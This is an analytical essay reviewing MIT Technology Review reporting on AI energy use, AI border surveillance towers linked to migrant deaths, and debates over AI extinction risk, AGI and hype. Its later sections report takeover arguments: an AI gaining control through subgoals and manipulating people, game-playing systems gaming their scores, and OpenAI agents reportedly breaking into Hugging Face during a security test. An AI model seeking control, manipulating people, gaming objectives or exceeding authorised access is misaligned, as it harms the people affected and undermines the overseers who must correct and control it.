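The larger language model has 50 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smaller one, and it used almost 60 times as much energy per answer. Generating one short video clip used about as much electricity as 500 answers from the larger model.

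O'Donnell and Crownhart imagined a charity runner who asks an AI model 15 questions about fundraising, and makes ten attempts at an image for a flyer and three at a video for Instagram. The questions use about 28 watt-hours, the images 12 and the videos about 2,830. The total of 2.9 kilowatt-hours is enough to run a microwave for more than three and a half hours.

In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Andy Masley accepted the measurements but thought this example would mislead readers. The three videos account for 98% of the total, which the reporters did not say. Someone who never makes videos could easily conclude that asking a chatbot questions uses a lot of electricity, when all the runner's questions and images together use about as much as running a microwave for three minutes. Masley was right about this. The example is easier to remember than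 O'Donnell and Crownhart's statement elsewhere in the article that individual users were not responsible for most of AI's demand for power.

Energy use was harder to estimate for closed models such as ChatGPT. The reporters warned against applying their measurements to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not disclosed its size or which data centres it used. Instead they quoted an estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per message from Epoch AI, a research group, and added that experts thought the real figure was probably higher. At 0.3 watt-hours each, a billion messages a day would use 109 gigawatt-hours a year, as much as 10,400 American homes.

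Masley thought the article exaggerated how little outsiders knew. He calculated that if Microsoft and OpenAI ran 800,000 advanced chips at full power all day, only to answer a billion messages, each message would use 13.4 watt-hours. He thought the true figure was much lower, partly because GPT-4o probably activates only some of its parameters for each answer, whereas the large Llama model uses all of them. His upper limit leaves out cooling and other equipment, which the magazine accounted for by doubling its figures. Doubling his would give about 27 watt-hours. The article could still have given readers an upper limit of this kind.

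The companies published their own figures within months. In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, and in August Google gave 0.24 watt-hours for a median text request to its Gemini app. Both are between the magazine's figures for the small and large Llama models, and close to Epoch AI's estimate. Google's figure is more useful because the company published its method and included cooling and idle machines, while Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated its average. Neither figure includes the energy used to train models, and Google's median is a poor guide to the longest and most demanding requests.

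The article's energy estimates for text hold up well. If Altman's figure is correct, the article's experts were also right that a ChatGPT message used more energy than Epoch AI had estimated, though only slightly more. The video estimate is less certain. It came from a single open model, and many readers told Masley they doubted the number could be so large.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, was frustrated that the article lumped together very different technologies as "AI", a common habit in discussions of energy. He agreed that the companies' secrecy made definitive numbers impossible. FlowingData (2025) noted that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that technology companies, data centre operators, utilities and hardware makers disclosed too little for reasonable national projections. The researchers suggested sharing anonymised data to protect trade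 secrets.

### Deaths near border towers

On 21 September 2026 the magazine published "Dying on Camera", a 15-month investigation of surveillance towers along the US-Mexico border. The news site Times of San Diego was also involved. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) begins with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before he turned 32. He was within range of three new towers, but landfill workers were the first to spot him. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower.

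The AI in such towers is supposed to prevent this. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs them, said the software in its autonomous towers detects moving objects, classifies them as people, vehicles or animals, and alerts agents, who decide how to respond. Current and former agents told O'Donnell and Guo that towers missed crossings, algorithms mistook groups of people for cattle, and agents were stretched too thin to follow up on alerts.

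MIT Technology Review's *How we made the first comprehensive map of deaths* (2026) describes how reporters worked out how many people had died near towers. They needed two maps that the government does not publish, one of deaths and one of towers. For deaths, they combined records from humanitarian groups with new ones from more than a dozen agencies. The largest gap was in Texas, so they requested files from sheriffs in 17 counties and received more than 4,000 usable pages from 14 of them. For towers, they started with a map by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and spent months checking satellite images to see when each tower had appeared. A medical examiner in Arizona helped them estimate when people had died, so they could exclude deaths that came before a tower.

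The reporters' data covered nearly 4,000 deaths and nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people, about a quarter of the total, died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the government has about 800 towers and the reporters could locate only three-quarters of them.

A death within range of a tower may not mean that the tower failed, because the government puts towers where people cross and hills can block a camera's view. The reporters modelled the terrain and found that most of the deaths were in places where it did not block the towers' view. According to MIT Technology Review's *She died at the San Diego border* (2026), they counted 138 cases around San Diego in four years, and a camera would have had a clear view of more than half the places where people found remains. Some cameras may not have been working, since the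 Border Patrol reported in a 2024 internal memo that 30% of its older towers were broken.

AI is to blame for a smaller share of the deaths than the total might suggest. Just over 110 of them occurred within range of the autonomous towers that Anduril, a defence technology company, has built since 2021. Many of the others occurred near older equipment. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security was still planning to add AI to 148 existing towers in March 2026.

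The reporters could not determine whether the system had missed a particular person or had raised an alert that nobody answered. CBP does not disclose its alerts, and it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Many bodies lie undiscovered for longer. Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, died near San Diego in September 2025, a mile from one tower. Searchers collected her remains about two weeks after her last voice message, so CBP might still have had footage to check, but it has no rule requiring it to look.

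Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed someone. CBP said it judges the technology by detection, coordination, agents' safety and results. The magazine thought neither had substantively answered its questions. General Dynamics, another manufacturer, referred reporters to CBP, and a third, Elbit, did not reply. Local officials in Texas approved a visit to the border, but the department's headquarters refused it.

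Anduril's reply is fair about any single death, but it cannot show that the towers work, and the government has little evidence of its own. MIT Technology Review's *4 ways to address the failures we found* (2026) called on CBP to audit deaths near towers, which sources said it had never done, and to investigate each death as a possible surveillance failure. It also called for better records of migrant deaths and of arrests that began with an alert. In 2017, Congress's auditors had found the data on such arrests unreliable.

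Even so, CBP plans to spend $1 billion on nearly 1,500 more towers by 2034, roughly tripling the total, and the law now requires every new tower to have AI. Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026) had covered the plan in July.

Within days of publication, Delia Ramirez, a Democratic member of the House Homeland Security Committee, cited the investigation when she announced a bill to end the tower programme. MIT Technology Review's *A congressional representative just proposed killing America's border tower program* (2026) reported that the bill was part of a larger proposal to replace the Department of Homeland Security and would be hard to pass in Congress, where some Democrats preferred to reform the department. By 13 October, Ramirez had introduced a bill to abolish the department and CBP, according to Zhang's *Rep. Delia Ramirez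 Introduces Landmark Bill to Abolish DHS, ICE, and CBP* (2026).

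## Extinction risk, alignment research and AI hype, 2023–2026

In the earlier cases, reporters could check what companies told them against leaked documents, photographs or measurements. Claims about existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future, are harder to check because they mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. Will Douglas Heaven has written much of the magazine's coverage of the subject since 2023. He has given prominent believers plenty of space while becoming blunter about his own doubts.

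### Hinton and Sutskever

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He left Google in spring 2023, partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how machines compare with people. He told Heaven in an interview that AI models were very close to being more intelligent than humans and would eventually be much more so.

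Hamilton (2023) explained Hinton's reasoning in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with some 100 trillion connections between them. Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, at most a hundredth as many. Yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so he suggested that it might have a better way of learning than the brain does. He said that a trained model can learn new things very quickly, although researchers had long considered neural networks slow learners because training takes so much data and energy.

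Hinton gave a second reason at the magazine's EmTech Digital conference, two days after The New York Times published his warnings. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he contrasted how people and models share knowledge. Someone who understands quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it to anyone else. But developers can run identical copies of a model on many computers, and when one copy learns something, the others can get it immediately.

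The comparison of size is the weaker argument. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so it could hold more knowledge than anyone even if it learned less efficiently. The point about sharing is harder to dismiss because nobody can copy a brain, but it describes training better than everyday use. Companies don't normally update a chatbot's underlying model with each conversation, so what one user teaches it doesn't immediately reach other users.

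Neither argument shows that a more intelligent machine would harm people. Hinton based that claim on subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself on the way to a larger one. He expected developers to give AI the ability to set subgoals, and thought a system would soon discover that more control helps with almost any goal. It would not need robots or weapons if it could manipulate people into acting for it. He also feared deliberate misuse, and told Heaven that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build highly intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians.

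Hinton admitted he had no solution. He thought stopping development might be rational but was unlikely, because Google has to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. He suggested that an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention might help limit military uses. His one hopeful thought was that all countries have a reason to cooperate, because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

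That October Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also gave the magazine a long interview, although the company had refused to speak to Hao for three years. He said he was now concentrating on how to stop a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people, from going rogue. Business Today (2023) quoted him as saying that such machines would "see things that we don't see". He and a colleague, Jan Leike, had set up a team to ensure that models do what people want and nothing more. OpenAI called this work superalignment, meaning alignment applied to superintelligence. Sutskever also thought that some people might choose to merge with AI.

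His remark about what machines will see points to the main technical difficulty. Developers align today's models largely by having people judge their answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

On 17 November OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The next day, Fortune (2023) used the interview to help explain who Sutskever was. The interview is good evidence of what worried Sutskever that autumn, but not of why he wanted Altman removed.

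### How the fear of extinction spread

Between the two interviews, Heaven looked into why so many people had started to take extinction seriously. The blogger Jonathan Low (2023) reprinted Heaven's June article, "How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI", under the title *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Two weeks before Heaven's article, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation that he called "agenda-pushing", had asked the world in a 22-word statement to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it.

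The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Heaven that the centre had chosen "extinction" over "existential risk" because the second phrase can mean many things. He did not want anyone to think the signatories meant damage to the economy.

Heaven took the underlying argument from a 2017 paper by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who had also signed. The argument is that people might build a machine that can outsmart every other intelligence, that they might be unable to control it, and that it might do things they do not want. The machine could then wipe out humanity, and no one could stop it.

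Each step is said only to be possible, so no one can infer from the conclusion how likely the disaster is. Vold accepted this, writing that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical and that estimates of their timing are subjective. Heaven similarly wrote that the scenarios sound like science fiction because they rest on "a string of what-ifs."

He added that some of the dangers do not require superintelligence. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, had just published a classification of them, ranging from a popular chatbot that advises millions of people to drop out of college to states with AI-powered superweapons. Hendrycks had studied how models behave on inputs unlike their training data, and he feared a broken system more than an all-powerful one. A broken system might achieve the goal people had set in a way nobody would have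 accepted.

Most of the other experts Heaven quoted were unconvinced. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, said there was no more evidence for them than there was in 1950. She thought ChatGPT had made the idea feel plausible because people are used to having conversations only with each other.

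Several of the critics also questioned the motives behind the warnings. Jenna Burrell of Data and Society, which studies technology's social effects, suspected that companies preferred to discuss hypothetical disasters while regulators were considering real limits on their business. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, pointed out that AI firms benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to fear. Heaven thought there was reason to be cynical, since a focus on extinction could draw attention away from discriminatory hiring software and misinformation.

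None of the signatories responds in the article to the charge about motives. That charge explains why a chief executive might exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't fit Hinton well, since he had just left Google. The danger could be real even if companies profit from talking about it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, gave the most useful answer because his view had changed. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2023 he was keeping an open mind and expected AI to cause massive problems, though he still could not see how it would lead to extinction.

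The AI Now Institute later cited Heaven's interview with Hinton in a critique of claims about AGI, to support the argument that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The interview is strong evidence that Hinton helped to build what he now fears, but it doesn't show that his warnings made companies move faster.

### The case against AGI

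In Science Friday's radio discussion *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (April 2025), the host asked Heaven what AGI meant. "I have no idea," he replied. He then gave the usual definition, a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as a person, but said it leaves open what a cognitive task is, how many the system must manage, and which person it must match. He didn't think AGI was coming soon, and predicted that some company would eventually just give the name to whatever it had made. He wanted people to pay attention to the effects of existing AI, which he said constantly amazed him.

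The other guest, Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, agreed with nearly all of this. She also argued that the vagueness is deliberate, because it encourages people to fill in the story and scare themselves. In her view, OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, shows what happens when corporations decide what intelligence means.

Chowdhury also argued that models that seem to cheat are simply maximising the score their developers chose, with no concept of wrongdoing. Early game-playing systems, for example, would drive a car backwards, or shoot all the other players and then collect the prizes. Hendrycks had described almost the same fault two years earlier. He thought it could become catastrophic in a more capable system, whereas Chowdhury treated it as a mistake in the instructions. They disagree largely about whether developers will find such mistakes before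 the systems are powerful enough for the mistakes to matter.

Heaven put his case more provocatively on 30 October 2025 in the essay "How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time", where he wrote that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory". One of his examples was Sutskever, who reportedly led OpenAI staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to prevent or control a rogue AGI. Heaven noted that once everybody was talking about AGI, companies started promising superintelligence instead. Mind Matters, a site whose writers were already sceptical, recommended the essay.

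The comparison describes believers' behavior well. If a goal has no fixed definition and gets a grander name whenever it becomes familiar, no result can prove its supporters wrong. But the essay's title suggests a secret, while the labs announce their plans in public. People can also chant about something that later turns out to be true, and the habits of the people who build the machines are poor evidence about whether machines will match people at most tasks.

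### "Hype Correction"

In December 2025 the magazine published "Hype Correction", a package of articles about the gap between what companies had promised and what AI could do. James O'Donnell examined Altman's public statements, and other writers covered a possible financial bubble, AI's effect on programmers, and whether it would replace lawyers, according to the Online News Association's *Hype Correction*. The association named the package a finalist for an award in AI reporting.

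Heaven's opening essay, reprinted in Low's *The Great (And Inevitable) AI Hype Correction of 2025* (2025), called 2025 "a year of reckoning" because the heads of the top AI companies had made promises they couldn't keep. His most prominent example of slowing progress was GPT-5, released that August. Altman had promised a PhD-level expert in any subject, but many users thought it was a modest update. Heaven compared the new models to smartphones, which still improve every year without exciting many people. He also warned against overreacting, because OpenAI had recently released the first reasoning models and he did not think the industry looked as if it had hit a wall.

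The best passage concerns a July 2025 study widely quoted as showing that 95% of businesses got no value from AI. Heaven explained that the researchers had counted only custom-built systems, and had treated any still in the pilot stage after six months as failures. They had not measured the value of ordinary chatbots, although employees at around 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work. The researchers were at MIT, which owns the magazine, but Heaven was as sceptical of their headline figure as he was of Altman's promises.

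He was similarly careful with a study by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The study found that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, failed at many simple workplace jobs on their own but did much better alongside people who knew the work.

He was less careful about AGI, writing that it had "become obvious" that large language models would not lead to it. He relied mainly on an interview in which Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people. On this view, a model can learn to solve a thousand algebra problems without learning algebra. The objection is serious, and Sutskever helped to create the technology, but he also heads a start-up that competes with the large labs. His opinion alone does not settle whether further research could fix the weakness.

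Heaven asked what would remain if investors in AI were wrong. The dot-com crash of 2000 left behind the cables and companies of the modern internet, but the mortgage crisis of 2008 left mostly debt. He saw no established business model for language models, and worried about deals in which the chipmaker Nvidia pays OpenAI, which then pays Nvidia. The investor Glenn Hutchins replied that nearly every data centre already had a solvent customer under contract for its whole output. Such contracts protect the data centres' owners, but the customers still need people to pay for the AI.

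The same package included an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely about the people whom the hype's collapse seemed to embarrass. He interviewed 20 specialists in AI safety and governance, often called "doomers" because they warn of catastrophe. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post about the article in Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, described the pressure on them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, had declared their predictions wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan thought disappointing progress had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

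Most of the 20 had moved their forecasts slightly later, and some were relieved. But Russell told Lovely that the argument had never depended on AGI being close. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that far more work on safety would be justified even if AGI were 30 years away. She said typical forecasts had shortened since ChatGPT appeared, from many decades to between a few years and 20 years.

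Lovely chose people committed to the cause, so it's not surprising that they stayed committed. Their answer to Sacks and Krishnan is still sound, because a disappointing product in 2025 is some evidence about when dangerous systems might arrive, but very little about whether people could control them. However, their answer leaves critics without an obvious test, and Heaven had the same complaint about AGI.

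The magazine returned to AI's limits in August 2026, reporting that models were improving rapidly at puzzles but still had trouble with spatial and abstract reasoning. In October it ran an analysis arguing that AI still fell short of genuine reasoning, according to Newsroom America. That argument depends largely on what "genuine" means. A system that solves hard problems by an unfamiliar process will affect scientists' jobs and computer security in the same way whether or not the process counts as genuine reasoning.

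### The September 2026 answers

By September 2026, warnings about extinction were coming from inside the labs again. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) listed the main ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs and governments to slow development together, and warned that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

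In a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people that month, 64% thought advanced AI would probably threaten humanity's survival eventually. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and a technology policy foundation had accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

The magazine held an online discussion for subscribers on 15 September about whether AI would really kill everyone. Half an hour was too short for all their questions, so Heaven and Grace Huckins answered more of them, starting with "Am I going to die?", in MIT Technology Review's *Could AI really kill us all?* three days later.

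Huckins replied that AI could well kill some people. Drones with AI were already doing so in Ukraine, and Huckins expected AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals to claim lives before long. Huckins thought it unlikely that AI would kill everybody, and was not yet preparing for that outcome. But a few eccentric and very knowledgeable people had been warning of it for years, and their predictions about AI's capabilities and about alignment had proved uncomfortably accurate. Huckins thought they therefore deserved to be taken seriously, though not that their worst predictions would necessarily come true.

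It is reasonable to listen to someone with a good record, and recent events supported this one. According to Newsroom America, the magazine had reported on 14 September that Amodei and Altman wanted a slowdown after incidents including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into it in July during a security test. But Huckins's answer did not list the successful predictions or give the number of failed ones, so readers could not judge how good the record was. Being right about what AI will be able to do also does not make someone right about whether it will kill everyone.

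Heaven thought the chance of an individual dying because of AI was above zero. The possibility that swarms of agents might attack vital infrastructure seemed less far-fetched to him than it once had. He considered an AI-designed disease, or an economic collapse that leads to war and famine, possible but unlikely. He rejected the idea that AI would kill all of humanity and regarded the scenarios in which it could as apocalyptic science fiction. He had made much the same objection in 2023.

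Their answers are similar, since both expected deaths from misuse or accidents and neither expected extinction, but one called it "unlikely" and the other said "no". Heaven's examples make the "no" harder to defend, because a disease designed with AI could kill a very large number of people. Killing everyone would still be much harder, and an argument for extinction has to explain how AI would do it. Hinton's worry about control was an attempt to explain this, because a system that kept its power could keep going after the first disaster.

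Carl Franzen, a journalist at VentureBeat, reached a conclusion similar to Heaven's. He believed that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could defend themselves with other powerful AI systems. The first reason holds only if good values come with intelligence, which alignment researchers doubt. The second is stronger, but it depends on the defending systems being successfully aligned. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to hurt each other.

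Heaven wrote about the public mood again in October, in MIT Technology Review's *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?* The head of an AI start-up had told him that its staff called themselves a self-loathing AI company, and Heaven joked that he must be a self-loathing AI journalist. He wrote that he loved his job but not what hype and zealots had done to the technology. In a Gallup poll that May, 71% of American adults opposed a new AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power station. Yet half of American adults now used chatbots, more than twice the share in 2023. Heaven concluded that people disliked AI itself less than the way companies forced it on them, and that regulation and rival products could still give them some say.
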